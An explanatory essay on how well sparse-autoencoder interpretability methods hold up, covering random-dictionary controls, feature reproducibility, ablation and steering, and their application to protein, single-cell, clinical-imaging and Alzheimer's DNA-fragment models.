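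The result for single concepts is more worrying. Korznikov and colleagues looked for the one unit in each dictionary that best predicted a property such as the topic of a news article or the sentiment of a review. The best unit was right 70 percent of the time in both the ordinary SAE and the dictionary with random directions. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. Among tens of thousands of units, some will correlate with almost any property by chance, much as random gene sets predicted breast cancer survival. A researcher who searches a dictionary for the unit that best predicts disease also has to run the same search on a random dictionary.

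Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomized the model instead of the dictionary in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. As a negative control, they fed a trained model random noise in place of each word. They scored descriptions of 100 features from each SAE. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. The gap between trained and random versions was clearer in the smaller models.

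Their examples suggest why. Features from the random networks tended to respond to a single word, such as "papers" or "small". A random network scrambles its input but preserves the identity of each word, and a feature for one word is very easy to describe. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words that shared a meaning, but this difference was not visible in the average score. Heap and colleagues do not conclude that SAEs find nothing in trained models. They cite earlier work on chess in which SAEs extracted much more structure from trained networks than from random ones. A single word already carries meaning, while a useful chess idea depends on how the pieces are arranged, so an SAE is less likely to find one in a random network.

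A leaf model with random weights would still pass colours and edges from layer to layer. An SAE trained on its activations might well contain a "pale stripe" feature, which might even predict disease, since the stripe is in the photographs. The concept would then be in the activations, but the leaf model would not have learned it through training.

A missing description counts somewhat against a feature, but the feature may still be real. Claye, Marschall and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Interpretable Biological Concepts in Single-Cell RNA-seq Foundation Models*, could not interpret nearly half of their SAE concepts, either by consulting an immunologist or by automatically comparing them with known pathways. They suggest that biologists may not yet know enough to recognize some of these concepts.

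### Whether the same features come back

If a feature belongs to the model, a second SAE trained on the same model should find it too. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with about 32,000 units each on one layer of a small Pythia model. The SAEs trained on the same data in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. An algorithm then paired every feature in one SAE with its best available match in the other. Paulo and Belrose counted a pair as shared if the two features were closely similar both in what activated them and in what they contributed to the reconstruction.

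By this standard, the two SAEs shared 42 percent of their features. For the larger model Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 units, the figure was 30 percent. Even with nine SAEs trained on the small model, about 35 percent of the features in a typical SAE appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these unmatched features were hard to describe, but some had excellent descriptions. One responded to formal legal wording and scored 0.91, while its closest match in the other SAE responded to punctuation and short connecting words.

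Earlier studies had been more reassuring. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* reported that its training runs were robust to changes in the seed, the number that sets the random starting point. Paulo and Belrose attribute the difference partly to dictionary size and partly to SAE design. Larger dictionaries overlapped less across seeds, and TopK SAEs overlapped less than SAEs trained with a penalty on activations.

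Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) offered a partial defence in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of the language model GPT-2 and estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in another run. About 52 percent reappeared in at least 95 percent of the runs, and about 10 percent reappeared in 5 percent or fewer. (These figures aren't directly comparable with the 42 percent, because the models and matching rules were different.) Removing stable features also damaged the model's predictions far more than removing unstable ones, even when the team removed four times as many unstable features to make up for their lower activity.

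As with the clock dictionaries, the individual directions of the unstable features differed between runs, but together they covered much the same region of the activation space, so they were not pure noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect artificially with 100 known features, 20 of them confined to a plane. The SAEs found the other 80 almost perfectly every time, but a feature in the plane had only about a one in four chance of reappearing. The team does not claim that every unstable feature in GPT-2 arises this way.

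When the experiment was repeated on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable features disappeared, but many descriptions still scored well for readability. Stability therefore distinguished the trained model from the random one better than the readability score did.

More training reduces instability only up to a point. After training on 10 billion words and word fragments, about 8 percent of the features were still unstable. An SAE trained with a penalty on activity had almost no unstable features, but it explained 83 percent of the variance, compared with 89 percent for a TopK SAE of similar sparsity. Gerasimov and colleagues avoided this trade-off by pooling the features from several runs, removing duplicates and starting a new dictionary from the features most likely to reappear. Other groups have tied the directions to examples in the data or combined several dictionaries into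 one.

As a practical minimum, the wheat researcher could train ten SAEs and check whether "pale stripe" reappears. If it doesn't, the ten dictionaries might still agree on a region of the activation space, which she could study as a whole. She should also retrain the leaf model itself, because all 96 dictionaries in the GPT-2 experiment came from a single copy of GPT-2. These checks can't rule out an error caused by the greenhouse lamps, which would affect every copy of the leaf model in the same way.

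### What ablation and steering add

A stable feature may still have no effect on the forecast. Ablation tests for an effect by removing the feature. When the researcher zeroed feature 212, accuracy fell from 90 to 80 percent. In steering, she instead adds the feature's direction to the activations and watches the output. In 2024, Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in its model Claude 3 Sonnet, and the model began to mention the bridge in unrelated conversations. If adding "pale stripe" to a healthy leaf's activations raises the risk score from 0.2 to 0.7, the direction can push the forecast toward disease.

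Both methods are experiments, so they give better evidence of use than a probe does, but they can still mislead. SAE directions are not perpendicular. If "pale stripe" has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with a direction for general paleness, then removing two units of stripe also removes one unit of paleness, and the loss of paleness may be what lowers accuracy. Setting a feature to zero can also put the network in a state unlike those that occurred in training. To keep it closer to those states, she can replace the feature's value with its value from another, randomly chosen photograph.

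Ablation can also miss a real dependence. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath and colleagues removed one layer of a language model at a time and found that later layers often compensated for part of the loss. Accuracy may therefore drop only slightly even when the model relied on the removed part.

Steering shows how a model's output changes when a researcher adds a direction to its internal activity. The direction may have a different effect in normal operation, and a large enough change in a meaningless direction can also alter a forecast. The researcher should therefore compare the result with the effects of random directions of the same length, and keep the activity within the range that real photographs produce.

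Korznikov and colleagues ran a demanding test of this kind. In a sentence about Paris, they replaced the values of some SAE units with their values for Tokyo, then checked whether the model placed Paris in Japan but still gave French as its language. The score averages success at changing the intended fact and success at leaving the others alone. Ordinary SAEs scored 0.72 to 0.74 in most settings, and soft-frozen ones up to 0.78. Dictionaries with fully random directions still reached 0.57 to 0.62. The method trains a mask to choose which units to swap, and with 73,728 units available, it can apparently find a workable combination even in a poor dictionary. A successful edit is therefore evidence that the combination controls the fact, but much weaker evidence that any single unit represents a concept.

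### Many explanations for one small network

Besides features, interpretability researchers often look for a circuit, a part of the network that produces the behaviour on its own, and for the algorithm that the circuit carries out. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data permit only one value for it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether explanations of networks are identifiable in this sense.

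Researchers trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough to check every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. On average, each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logical operations such as AND and OR.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network. XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A". To test whether a neuron stores an intermediate result, such as "A or B", they ran the network on one input, inserted the neuron's value from another input, and checked whether the output changed as it would in the algorithm. Both algorithms passed perfectly, in 159 different placements. The ambiguity therefore remains even when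 the test is causal rather than correlational.

Increasing the hidden layers from two to five neurons raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training the network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number, up to about four tasks. XOR has only four possible inputs, which constrain an explanation very little, and a scientific model has to handle far more. Still, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, so size and realistic data do not guarantee a single explanation.

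An engineer who wants to correct a fault can reasonably accept an explanation that isn't unique, as long as it helps them predict and control the network. Méloux and colleagues point to an earlier dispute over interventions that may activate dormant pathways, which are routes through the network that it does not normally use. Critics said that such interventions misrepresent the mechanism, while defenders replied that the resulting explanations still let people predict and manipulate the model. That reply doesn't help a scientist much if the aim is to learn something new from the model, because two incompatible algorithms would teach different things.

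### The dispute over group multiplication

The same problem led to a disagreement about networks that multiply permutations. A permutation is a way of rearranging objects, and multiplying two of them means doing one rearrangement after the other. Five objects have 120 permutations, so there are 14,400 ordered pairs to multiply. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) trains a network on 40 percent of the pairs and tests it on the other 8,640. Small networks with one hidden layer can learn to do this perfectly. Researchers can examine every weight and input, and mathematicians have understood the task for more than a century, so it should be an easy case for interpretability.

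*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) proposed that the networks combine permutations by multiplying matrices. Mathematicians can assign a matrix to every permutation so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined permutation. According to this account, the network looks up the matrices for its two inputs, multiplies them and finds the permutation that fits the result. The evidence included the pattern of activity in the neurons, its correlation with the outputs, and ablations.

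In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) recreated the same setup but found no matrix multiplication, except in the trivial case where the matrix is a single number, +1 or −1. They argued that individual neurons detect simple facts about a permutation, such as whether object 1 ends up in place 5. All the permutations that share such a fact form a coset.

When two rearrangements of five objects are applied in turn, object 1 ends up in place 5 only if the first puts it in the place from which the second fills place 5. A neuron can check whether these two places match by addition. The network gives the five places the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 for one input and the opposite values for the other, so the sum is zero if the places match. There are 25 such facts, one for each pairing of an object with a final place, and together they determine the resulting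 permutation.

Stander and colleagues tested this account on 128 networks. Removing the neurons that did not fit the coset pattern left accuracy unchanged in 126 of them. Reversing the sign of one input's values reduced accuracy to zero, while reversing both signs did no harm, because matching values still cancelled. The original neurons turned any negative sum into zero, which made it look like a match. If the coset account is right, turning negative sums into positive ones instead should improve the network, which the matrix account had not predicted. When the researchers made this change, the average error measure fell from about two millionths to less than a trillionth.

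Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found this seemingly strong case incomplete. They observed that the network's matrices move a small set of points, and that each permutation only rearranges these points among themselves. A coset is then the set of permutations that send one particular point to another. Both earlier accounts had therefore described something real about individual neurons, but had not explained how the neurons combine to give the right answer.

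Wu and colleagues also repeated the coset interventions on a network they knew the coset account could not fit, and the results went in the same direction. An account can therefore pass a series of intervention tests and still be wrong about the network. They concluded that failing such a test is strong evidence against an explanation, while passing it is weaker evidence in favour.

Wu and colleagues also used a stricter test, the compact proof, from *Compact proofs of model performance via mechanistic interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024). A computer can establish the accuracy of one of these networks by trying all 14,400 pairs, which took about 2.2 seconds. If people understand how the network works, they should be able to write a program that guarantees its accuracy with less computation. Wu and colleagues turned their explanation into such a program and ran it on 100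 networks. It took about 0.75 seconds and guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 of them. It guaranteed nothing for about half, and inspection showed that many of these networks deviated from the explanation. A program based on the coset account guaranteed nothing for any of the 100.

The coset result is less damning than it sounds, because Wu and colleagues wrote that program and say some of its assumptions may have been too pessimistic. Their own account covers only about half of the networks they trained. Nobody has a comparable proof for a large scientific model, where trying every input is impossible and the right answers are often unknown.

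The repeated interventions are easier to copy. The wheat researcher could remove every pale stripe from her photographs, train a second leaf model on them, and repeat the extraction and ablation. The second model cannot have learned to use stripes, so if zeroing its closest match to feature 212 also lowers accuracy by ten points, her original ablation was not evidence that the first model uses the stripe.

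## What do concepts taken from biological models say about biology?

Biologists keep large databases of what proteins and genes do, so a researcher with a biological model can check thousands of features in an afternoon. The usual workflow has four steps:

1. Run many proteins, stretches of DNA or cells through the model and record the activations.
2. Train an SAE on them.
3. Compare the places where each feature is active with the entries in a database, and label the feature with its best match.
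4. Treat consistent features without a match as possible discoveries.

The matches serve as a positive control, a test on material where the right answer is already known. Suppose the wheat researcher compares her 4,000 features with a handbook of plant diseases and finds that 800 match an entry. This shows that her SAE can recover real properties of leaves. But the other 3,200 features failed this check, so she can't assume they are as sound as the 800, and any one of them may not correspond to anything real.

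A feature can also lack a match because the database is incomplete. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* reports that a standard collection of short functional patterns in proteins had only about 350 entries in 2025. Claye and colleagues object that matching features to known pathways limits interpretation to existing knowledge. They paired cells in which a concept was active with the most similar cells in which it was inactive, then replaced the first cells' gene measurements with the second cells', one gene at a time, to see which genes the concept depended on. This method can describe a concept that no database contains, but someone still has to check whether it is true.

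### Protein and DNA models

A protein language model learns by predicting hidden amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, in millions of natural sequences. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained SAEs on a small version of one such model, ESM-2. Each of its six layers has 320 neurons, which they expanded into 10,240 features. They compared these features with 433 kinds of annotation in Swiss-Prot, a curated protein database.

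The score for each match combines two numbers. Precision, *P*, is the share of the amino acids activating the feature that carry the annotation. Recall, *R*, is the share of annotated stretches in which the feature is active at least once. The combined score, F1, is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), and 1 is perfect. One feature was active on only two positions in a type of protein region that is hundreds of amino acids long. Its recall and F1 were both 1 because recall counted whole regions. If recall had counted every amino acid, it would have been 0.011 and F1 about 0.02. Counting whole regions avoids penalizing features that are more specific than the database, but it also allows any narrow pattern found in every copy of a region to be labeled with the region's name.

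In the best layer, 2,548 features scored above 0.5 on both halves of the data, while at most 46 neurons did in any layer. The features covered up to 143 different annotations, compared with 15 for the neurons. When Simon and Zou shuffled ESM-2's weights and repeated the procedure, hundreds of features still responded to single amino acids, but none matched a complex annotation. So the matches depended on what ESM-2 had learned. Readability scores often can't show this.

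A feature can match a label that doesn't describe what it detects. *Interpreting features in protein language models using sparse autoencoders* (2025), the study behind the InterProt website, found that many features are highly active only on specific protein families. Members of a family descend from a common ancestor and share many properties. If they all bind zinc, a feature that only detects the family will match the label "zinc binding". To check whether ancestry is a confounder, researchers should test the feature on unrelated proteins that also bind zinc.

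Researchers can also check features against laboratory measurements rather than databases. In deep mutational scanning, biologists make thousands of variants of a protein and measure how well each one works. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* found that proteins lost more function when a mutation silenced an annotated feature at more positions. The SAE had not used these measurements, so this is good evidence that the annotated features as a group track something that matters for protein function.

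Simon and Zou also used features to look for gaps in Swiss-Prot. Feature 939 responds to one amino acid in a known pattern called the Nudix box. All but one of the proteins that strongly activated it had the Nudix label, and a second database, InterPro, lists the pattern in that protein too. InterPro also confirmed a missing label for a family of protein-cutting enzymes. A third feature suggested where certain bacterial enzymes bind a sugar compound and magnesium, but Simon and Zou say this still needs validation.

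Later, *Towards functional annotation with latent protein language model features* (Silberg, Simon and Zou, 2025) automated the search and identified at least 491 labels missing from CATH, a database that classifies proteins by shape. It also reported 615 features that picked out consistently similar structures in unannotated proteins from environmental DNA. Such results can save biologists a lot of work, but most of them extend a known concept to another protein. The two confirmed labels were correct and missing from Swiss-Prot, but people already knew them.

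Swiss-Prot labels matched fewer than 20 percent of the features. Simon and Zou had the language model Claude describe a sample of 1,200 features and then predict how strongly other proteins would activate them. The median correlation between the predicted and actual activations was 0.72, so many of the features respond to a consistent pattern. One feature without a Swiss-Prot label detects a spiral shape called a hexapeptide beta helix, which biologists already knew about, so a feature with no match in the database may still represent something known.

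The best-known example for DNA is feature 19746 of Evo 2. The model's developers associated it with prophages, which are viral DNA that has become part of a bacterium's genome. *LAMBDA*, a benchmark for prophage detection, tested the feature on its own set of genomes. In some genomes the feature was active only in the prophage regions, but in others it was noisy or active elsewhere. It scored 0.636 on average, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.680 for a classifier trained on top of Evo 2. The feature clearly carries information about prophages, but "prophage" is only an approximate label for it.

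### The atlases of Geneformer and scGPT

Single-cell models learn from measurements of which genes are active in individual cells. Two of the best known are Geneformer, trained on about 30 million cells, and scGPT, trained on about 33 million. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) trained an SAE on every layer of both models, obtaining 82,525 features from Geneformer and 24,527 from scGPT.

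The total of over 107,000 features mostly reflects the dictionary size Kendiukhov chose. He gave each of Geneformer's 18 layers a dictionary of 4,608 features, four times the layer's 1,152 dimensions, and nearly all of them were active at least once. He concludes that the model represents at least 82,525 biological concepts in 1,152 dimensions, but 82,525 is the sum across all 18 layers.

He also reports that a standard method for finding the main directions of variation misses 99.8 percent of the features. But he compared each layer's features with only 50 such directions. Because the features are nearly perpendicular to one another, only about two could lie close to any one direction, so roughly 98 percent would have counted as missed regardless of what they meant.

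To label a feature, Kendiukhov took the 20 genes that activated it most and tested whether they overlapped with known gene sets in five databases. Suppose a cell has 2,000 active genes, 100 of which belong to a pathway. Twenty genes drawn at random would include one pathway gene on average, and six or more only about once in 3,000 draws. After correcting for multiple tests, Kendiukhov found at least one match for 52 percent of Geneformer's features and 31 percent of scGPT's. The figure for single layers ranged from 29 to 59 percent.

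Random draws are a weak baseline here because genes in the same pathway tend to be active together, so any method that groups genes by joint activity will find many matches. The criteria for some of the other labels were even easier to meet. In one scGPT layer, 99 percent of the features were associated with at least one of 56 cell types.

Kendiukhov examined the unmatched features in four layers of Geneformer. Between 95 and 98.5 percent of them belonged to groups of features that tend to be active together and include labeled ones. He warns that this is weak evidence, since each layer had only 6 to 12 groups, which covered nearly every feature. Only 2 to 3 percent of the unmatched features formed clusters based on shared genes. He concludes that most unmatched features are probably not random noise, but that this does not make them biologically meaningful.

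To test causation, he chose 50 well-labeled Geneformer features, zeroed them one at a time, and measured how the model's predictions changed. The change was typically 2.36 times as large for genes that matched the feature's label as for other genes, and for one feature the ratio was 114.5. Some of this difference is built into the test, because a feature is labeled from the genes on which it is most active, and zeroing the feature most directly affects the genes where it was active. A comparison with unlabeled features of similar activity would show how much of the effect is due to biology.

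In scGPT, the same ratio was 0.98, so there was no sign of a specific effect. But Kendiukhov no longer had the original gene measurements and had set every gene to the same value, so the experiment was not a fair test of scGPT.

### The perturbation test

The last test compared Geneformer's features with experiments on living cells. Biologists had already used CRISPRi, a technique that reduces the activity of a chosen gene, on thousands of genes in a line of leukaemia cells. Kendiukhov selected 100 of these genes, including 48 that code for transcription factors with known targets. A transcription factor is a protein that turns other genes up or down. For each gene, he ran 20 treated cells through Geneformer and looked for features whose activity had changed. For the transcription factors, he then checked whether the top genes of those features included the factor's known targets more often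 than expected by chance.

Reducing a gene's activity changed at least one feature in 92 percent of cases. But the changed features matched the known targets for only 3 of the 48 transcription factors, or about 6 percent, far below the study's 30 percent criterion for success. At a threshold of 0.05, 48 tests would produce two or three passes by chance.

Kendiukhov had trained the SAE on only one type of cell, so it might have missed the relevant features. He therefore trained new SAEs on a mixture of the leukaemia cells and immune, kidney and lung cells. Five of 48 factors then passed, up from three, but none of the original three passed again, so the small improvement looks like chance. He concludes that the limitation lies in Geneformer, not the SAE.

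That conclusion is plausible but stronger than the evidence supports. The new SAEs had the same design as the old ones, and the database of known targets is incomplete. With 20 cells per factor, an average of only 2.5 features responded, which leaves few chances for a match. Running the same test on the raw gene measurements would help. If a factor's known targets don't stand out there either, there is little reason to expect Geneformer's features to reveal them.

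A second experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026), Kendiukhov zeroed features in early layers and recorded which later features changed. Some of the resulting chains resemble textbook pathways, such as one that leads from DNA damage to a halt in cell division. In Geneformer, about 53 percent of the links between labeled features joined features that shared a database term. But when he used the links to predict whether genes would go up or down in the CRISPRi data, they were right only 56.4 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. His interventions show that the links are causal inside the model, but they are a poor guide to what causes what in the cell.

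### How co-expression passes the early tests

Kendiukhov's explanation is that the models learned co-expression (which genes tend to be active together) but little about which genes control which. Suppose factor T turns on ten genes, factor U turns on another ten, and both factors are active whenever a cell divides. In ordinary cells, the activity of all twenty genes rises and falls together. A model trained to predict hidden genes from visible ones can do well by treating them as one group, and an SAE may find a feature for that group.

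The feature passes the database test because all twenty genes are listed under cell division. It passes the ablation test because the model uses the group to predict its members. But when a biologist turns down T, expression falls in only the first ten genes. The feature may weaken a little, but it doesn't separate T's genes from U's. Nothing in the training data would have led the model to separate them, because T and U were always active together.

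Researchers can still use the feature to identify dividing cells, but they would be wrong to read it as a list of genes that T controls. Kendiukhov suggests also training future models on the results of perturbations, which would give them data in which T and U don't always change together.

### A blood-cell map extracted from scGPT

Kendiukhov had more success studying how blood cells develop, a question that co-expression can help answer. Stem cells in the bone marrow develop step by step into red blood cells, T cells and other types, and their gene activity changes as they do. Goodfire had found that Evo 2's activations contain a map of the evolutionary tree. In *Discovery of a Hematopoietic Manifold in scGPT*, Kendiukhov (2026) looked for a similar map of blood-cell development and tried to turn it into a tool that works without the rest of the model.

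The extraction had three stages. First, he copied matrices of fixed weights from scGPT's attention heads, the units that combine information from different genes. Second, he trained a small adaptor to convert their output into ten numbers that give each cell's position on the map. He trained it until the distances between groups of cells matched the number of developmental steps between them in a standard tree of blood cells. Third, he added small classifiers for particular tasks, such as telling two kinds of T cell apart.

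Because of the second stage, the tree itself came from existing biology. The experiment could show only whether scGPT's weights help a small adaptor place cells from new donors correctly on that tree.

AI agents had rejected dozens of other candidate maps in an automated search before finding this one, so the controls matter. In a permutation test, shuffled data almost never matched the tree as well (p = 0.0005). The same procedure failed when the agents applied it to a different biological target. The map then held up on 564,253 cells not used in the discovery. With the adaptor frozen, it also worked on a separate group of seven donors, where distances on the map had a correlation of 0.5 with distances on the tree.

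In a small panel of lung cells, the correlation failed to generalize across the tree. It was 0.69 for donors left out of training but only 0.06 for whole branches left out. Testing only on left-out donors would have made this look like a success.

Kendiukhov also compared the tool with established methods for ordering cells from least to most mature. Its average correlation with the known order, ignoring direction, was 0.44, compared with 0.33 for the best established method. Results on classification were mixed. The comparison covered 88 splits of the data but only 15 different test donors, so the splits were far from independent. The tool had an advantage because he had trained its adaptor on distances from the same tree that supplied the known order.

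It is also hard to tell how much scGPT contributed. The first two stages only multiply and add, so together they compute each coordinate as a weighted sum of 1,200 gene measurements. A researcher could fit such sums directly to the measurements, without scGPT. A small neural network trained on the raw measurements was better than the extracted tool at identifying developmental stages but worse at separating similar cell types, which suggests that scGPT's weights add something. Giving the same adaptor a random matrix instead of scGPT's would test this more directly. A second map, of communication between cells, beat a simple statistical summary of the data by only 0.006.

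Kendiukhov then compressed the tool and found that a single attention head out of 96 did about as well as the original combination of heads. A further simplified version had 64 components. When these were removed one at a time, four of them accounted for 66 percent of the total effect, and their genes corresponded to known types of blood cell. But with only those four, accuracy at identifying the main branches fell from 0.82 to 0.57. The method is compact and possibly useful, but the biology it represents was already known.

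### Glyph and the search through clinical records

Of these projects, Glyph follows the omics rules most closely. Holland, Kumar and colleagues introduced the open-source system in *Glyph* (2026) and applied it to abdominal CT scans, radiologists' reports and laboratory results from 41,628 patients. A separate model processed each type of data, and each model had its own SAE. Together, the SAEs produced 4,285 features.

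The team kept discovery separate from confirmation. It trained the SAEs on 14,652 patients at one site and tested every feature against 141 diseases that might appear one to four years after the scan. Because this required 604,185 tests, the team divided 0.05 by that number and accepted only p-values up to 8 × 10⁻⁸. This left 4,463 associations involving 397 features. The team then applied the SAEs unchanged to three other groups of patients.

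| Patients | Associations that replicated |
|---|---|
| Internal test group | 69.3% |
| First external site | 74.3% |
| Second external site, in another state | 54.7% |

The second external site had too few laboratory results, so its figure covers only scans and reports. The design resembles the rule geneticists adopted, and it makes chance an unlikely explanation for most of the associations.

Confounding is more of a problem. For example, a feature for fluid in the abdomen predicted liver cancer, but scarring of the liver can cause both. Holland and colleagues therefore adjusted each association for age, sex, race, weight, alcohol and smoking, and for the ten other features most strongly related to the feature being tested. After adjustment, 1,198 of the 4,463 associations (27 percent) remained at the discovery site. The fluid feature lost 54 of its 68 associations. A feature for liver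 scarring kept most of its links with liver disease, as expected if the adjustment works.

Most of the surviving features are named after familiar signs, such as an enlarged spleen or poor kidney function. To test whether they add to published knowledge, the team had an AI agent screen 342,647 papers, and reproduced 411 published markers in its own data. Adding ten Glyph features per disease to the published markers raised the average AUROC for 21 diseases from 0.749 to 0.774 in held-out patients. Predictions for dementia and Alzheimer's disease did not improve significantly. The higher average does not show that any of the concepts are new, because measuring a known sign more consistently can also improve predictions.

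The most interesting candidate is I87, a pattern in the scans around the liver and gallbladder that nobody has been able to name. It predicted 96 of the 141 diseases, including some from every disease group, and at least three quarters of those associations replicated at each site. After adjustment, 52 of the associations remained at the discovery site. I87 often occurs in patients who have had their gallbladder removed, but neither the surgery nor known liver disease accounted for its predictions. Holland and colleagues suggest that it may be a previously unrecognized sign of risk throughout the body.

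The breadth of I87 is also a reason for caution, because a pattern that predicts nearly everything may reflect how ill patients are in general, or how hospitals scan their sickest patients. For instance, doctors often avoid injecting contrast dye in patients with weak kidneys, and scans without dye look different. Many hospitals do this, so an association that arose this way would replicate across sites. A researcher could check for this by comparing patients who had the same type of scan for the same reason.

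The outcomes come from billing codes, which may record a disease long after it began, so some of the predictions may be late diagnoses. Every patient also had a medical reason for an abdominal scan, so the sample doesn't represent healthy people. Holland and colleagues acknowledge both problems and say stronger validation would need prospective studies with predefined diagnostic criteria. For I87, radiologists would first have to work out what the pattern looks like, so that another hospital could measure it without the model.

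## Has interpretability found a new Alzheimer's biomarker?

In January 2026, Goodfire and Prima Mente, a company that builds AI models of brain disease, said they had found a new class of biomarker for Alzheimer's disease by examining a model. The proposed biomarker is the length of DNA fragments in the blood. Unlike I87, it is a concept that any laboratory with a sequencing machine can measure. On its *Life Sciences* page, Goodfire calls this the first major finding in the natural sciences to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model, which is a large model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to particular tasks.

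When a cell dies, enzymes cut up its DNA, and some of the pieces enter the blood as cell-free DNA. *Circulating Cell-free DNA Fragmentomics Detection and Beyond* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives its half-life as 15 to 30 minutes, so a blood sample mostly reflects recent cell death. DNA in a cell winds around protein spools called nucleosomes, which shield it, so the enzymes don't cut at random. According to *Cell-free DNA size deconvolution resolves nucleosomal origins and reveals tumor-associated fragmentomic alterations* (2026), about 147 base pairs, or letters of DNA, wrap around the core of the spool, and a linking protein stabilizes another 20 or so. The most common fragment is therefore about 167 base pairs long. Fragmentomics is the study of these cutting patterns.

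Cell-free DNA also carries methylation, chemical tags whose pattern differs between cell types. A fragment's tags can therefore indicate what kind of cell it came from, such as a neuron or a white blood cell. Most earlier studies of blood DNA in Alzheimer's disease examined methylation, and the two companies expected their model to rely on it too.

### From Pleiades to eleven measurements

Prima Mente trained the model, Pleiades, on 1.9 trillion tokens of human DNA, each standing for one letter or one methyl tag. The largest version has 7 billion parameters. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes how Prima Mente adapted it to Alzheimer's. The company obtained over 30 billion DNA fragments from the blood of 81 people in an Oxford University study, about half of whom had a clinical diagnosis of the disease. The patients and controls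 were similar in age and sex. Prima Mente kept only fragments from regions of the genome where methylation differs between relevant cell types. Pleiades turned each fragment into a list of numbers. A second network combined these lists into a summary of each region, combined the region summaries into one summary per person, and used that to predict the diagnosis.

Pleiades diagnoses Alzheimer's from DNA fragments, which no doctor can do, but how well it does this is less clear. The trade publication GEN reports an "89% success rate" for early Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease, rising to 97% when the company added protein markers such as p-tau217, but doesn't define success.

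To find out what the model was using, Goodfire's researchers trained probes on its last layer. The probes predicted a fragment's length and methylation accurately, but its position in the genome less accurately. They then trained an SAE on the same layer and used attribution to find the features that mattered most. Nine features accounted for most of the model's performance at classifying patients, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length.

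It is not surprising that the activations carry information about fragment length, because Pleiades processes a fragment letter by letter and a longer fragment takes more steps. Even a network with random weights might preserve that information. The nine features are better evidence, since they are relevant to whether the prediction depends on length. But Goodfire describes no comparison with nine randomly chosen features. If most of the dictionary correlates with length, almost any nine would have correlated with it. Goodfire's *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer’s detection* reports that the team also ablated the dominant signals, but gives no figures for the effect.

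When the team reduced the model's activations to three dimensions, fragments of different lengths lay along a U-shaped curve. The researchers measured how sharply the curve bent because they thought the model might represent some lengths more precisely than others. Their results section reports the least curvature near 167 base pairs, but their discussion section reports curvature peaks at 147 and 167. One of these must be a mistake, and until somebody corrects it, the curve is weak evidence that Pleiades represents these lengths differently from others.

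Next, the team looked for a simpler classifier that people could read. It computed seven measures of fragment length, such as the mean, the median and the share of fragments below a certain size, in each of 354 regions, which gave 2,478 candidate measurements. A selection procedure reduced these to 11, which the team combined in a logistic regression. This model multiplies each measurement by a fixed weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability.

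Goodfire calls this step distillation, but the team seems to have fitted the regression to the patients' diagnoses, whereas the rule for wheat leaves in the opening section copied the leaf model's forecasts. The regression therefore tests directly whether fragment length predicts the disease, which is the more important question for a biomarker. It doesn't show that Pleiades makes its predictions in the same way. Checking whether the regression and Pleiades agree about individual patients, including the ones they get wrong, would help test that.

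### The results on 25 people

The team tested the regression on 25 people from a separate cohort, OPTIMA (the Oxford Project to Investigate Memory and Ageing). These people differed from the first 81 in age, in how doctors had made the diagnosis, and possibly in how laboratories had collected and sequenced the samples. For comparison, the team applied the same selection procedure to methylation and to an estimate of how much of the DNA in each region came from a particular type of cell.

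| Measurements in the classifier | AUROC in OPTIMA | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Cell type | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| Fragment length and methylation | 0.84 | 0.67–0.99 |
| Fragment length and cell type | 0.83 | 0.65–0.96 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

The intervals are wide because there were only 25 people. If 12 of them had Alzheimer's, the AUROC is computed from 156 pairs of one patient and one control (12 × 13), and the fragment classifier ranked about 122 of those pairs correctly. Each patient is in 13 pairs, so one patient's misleading sample could change the AUROC by up to 0.08.

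A score of 0.78 is probably better than chance. A classifier with no predictive power would do that well on 25 people only about once in a hundred tries. But this assumes that the team fixed the classifier before it first looked at OPTIMA, and Goodfire doesn't say whether it did. The table contains six classifiers, and any others that the team tried but didn't report would make a lucky result more likely.

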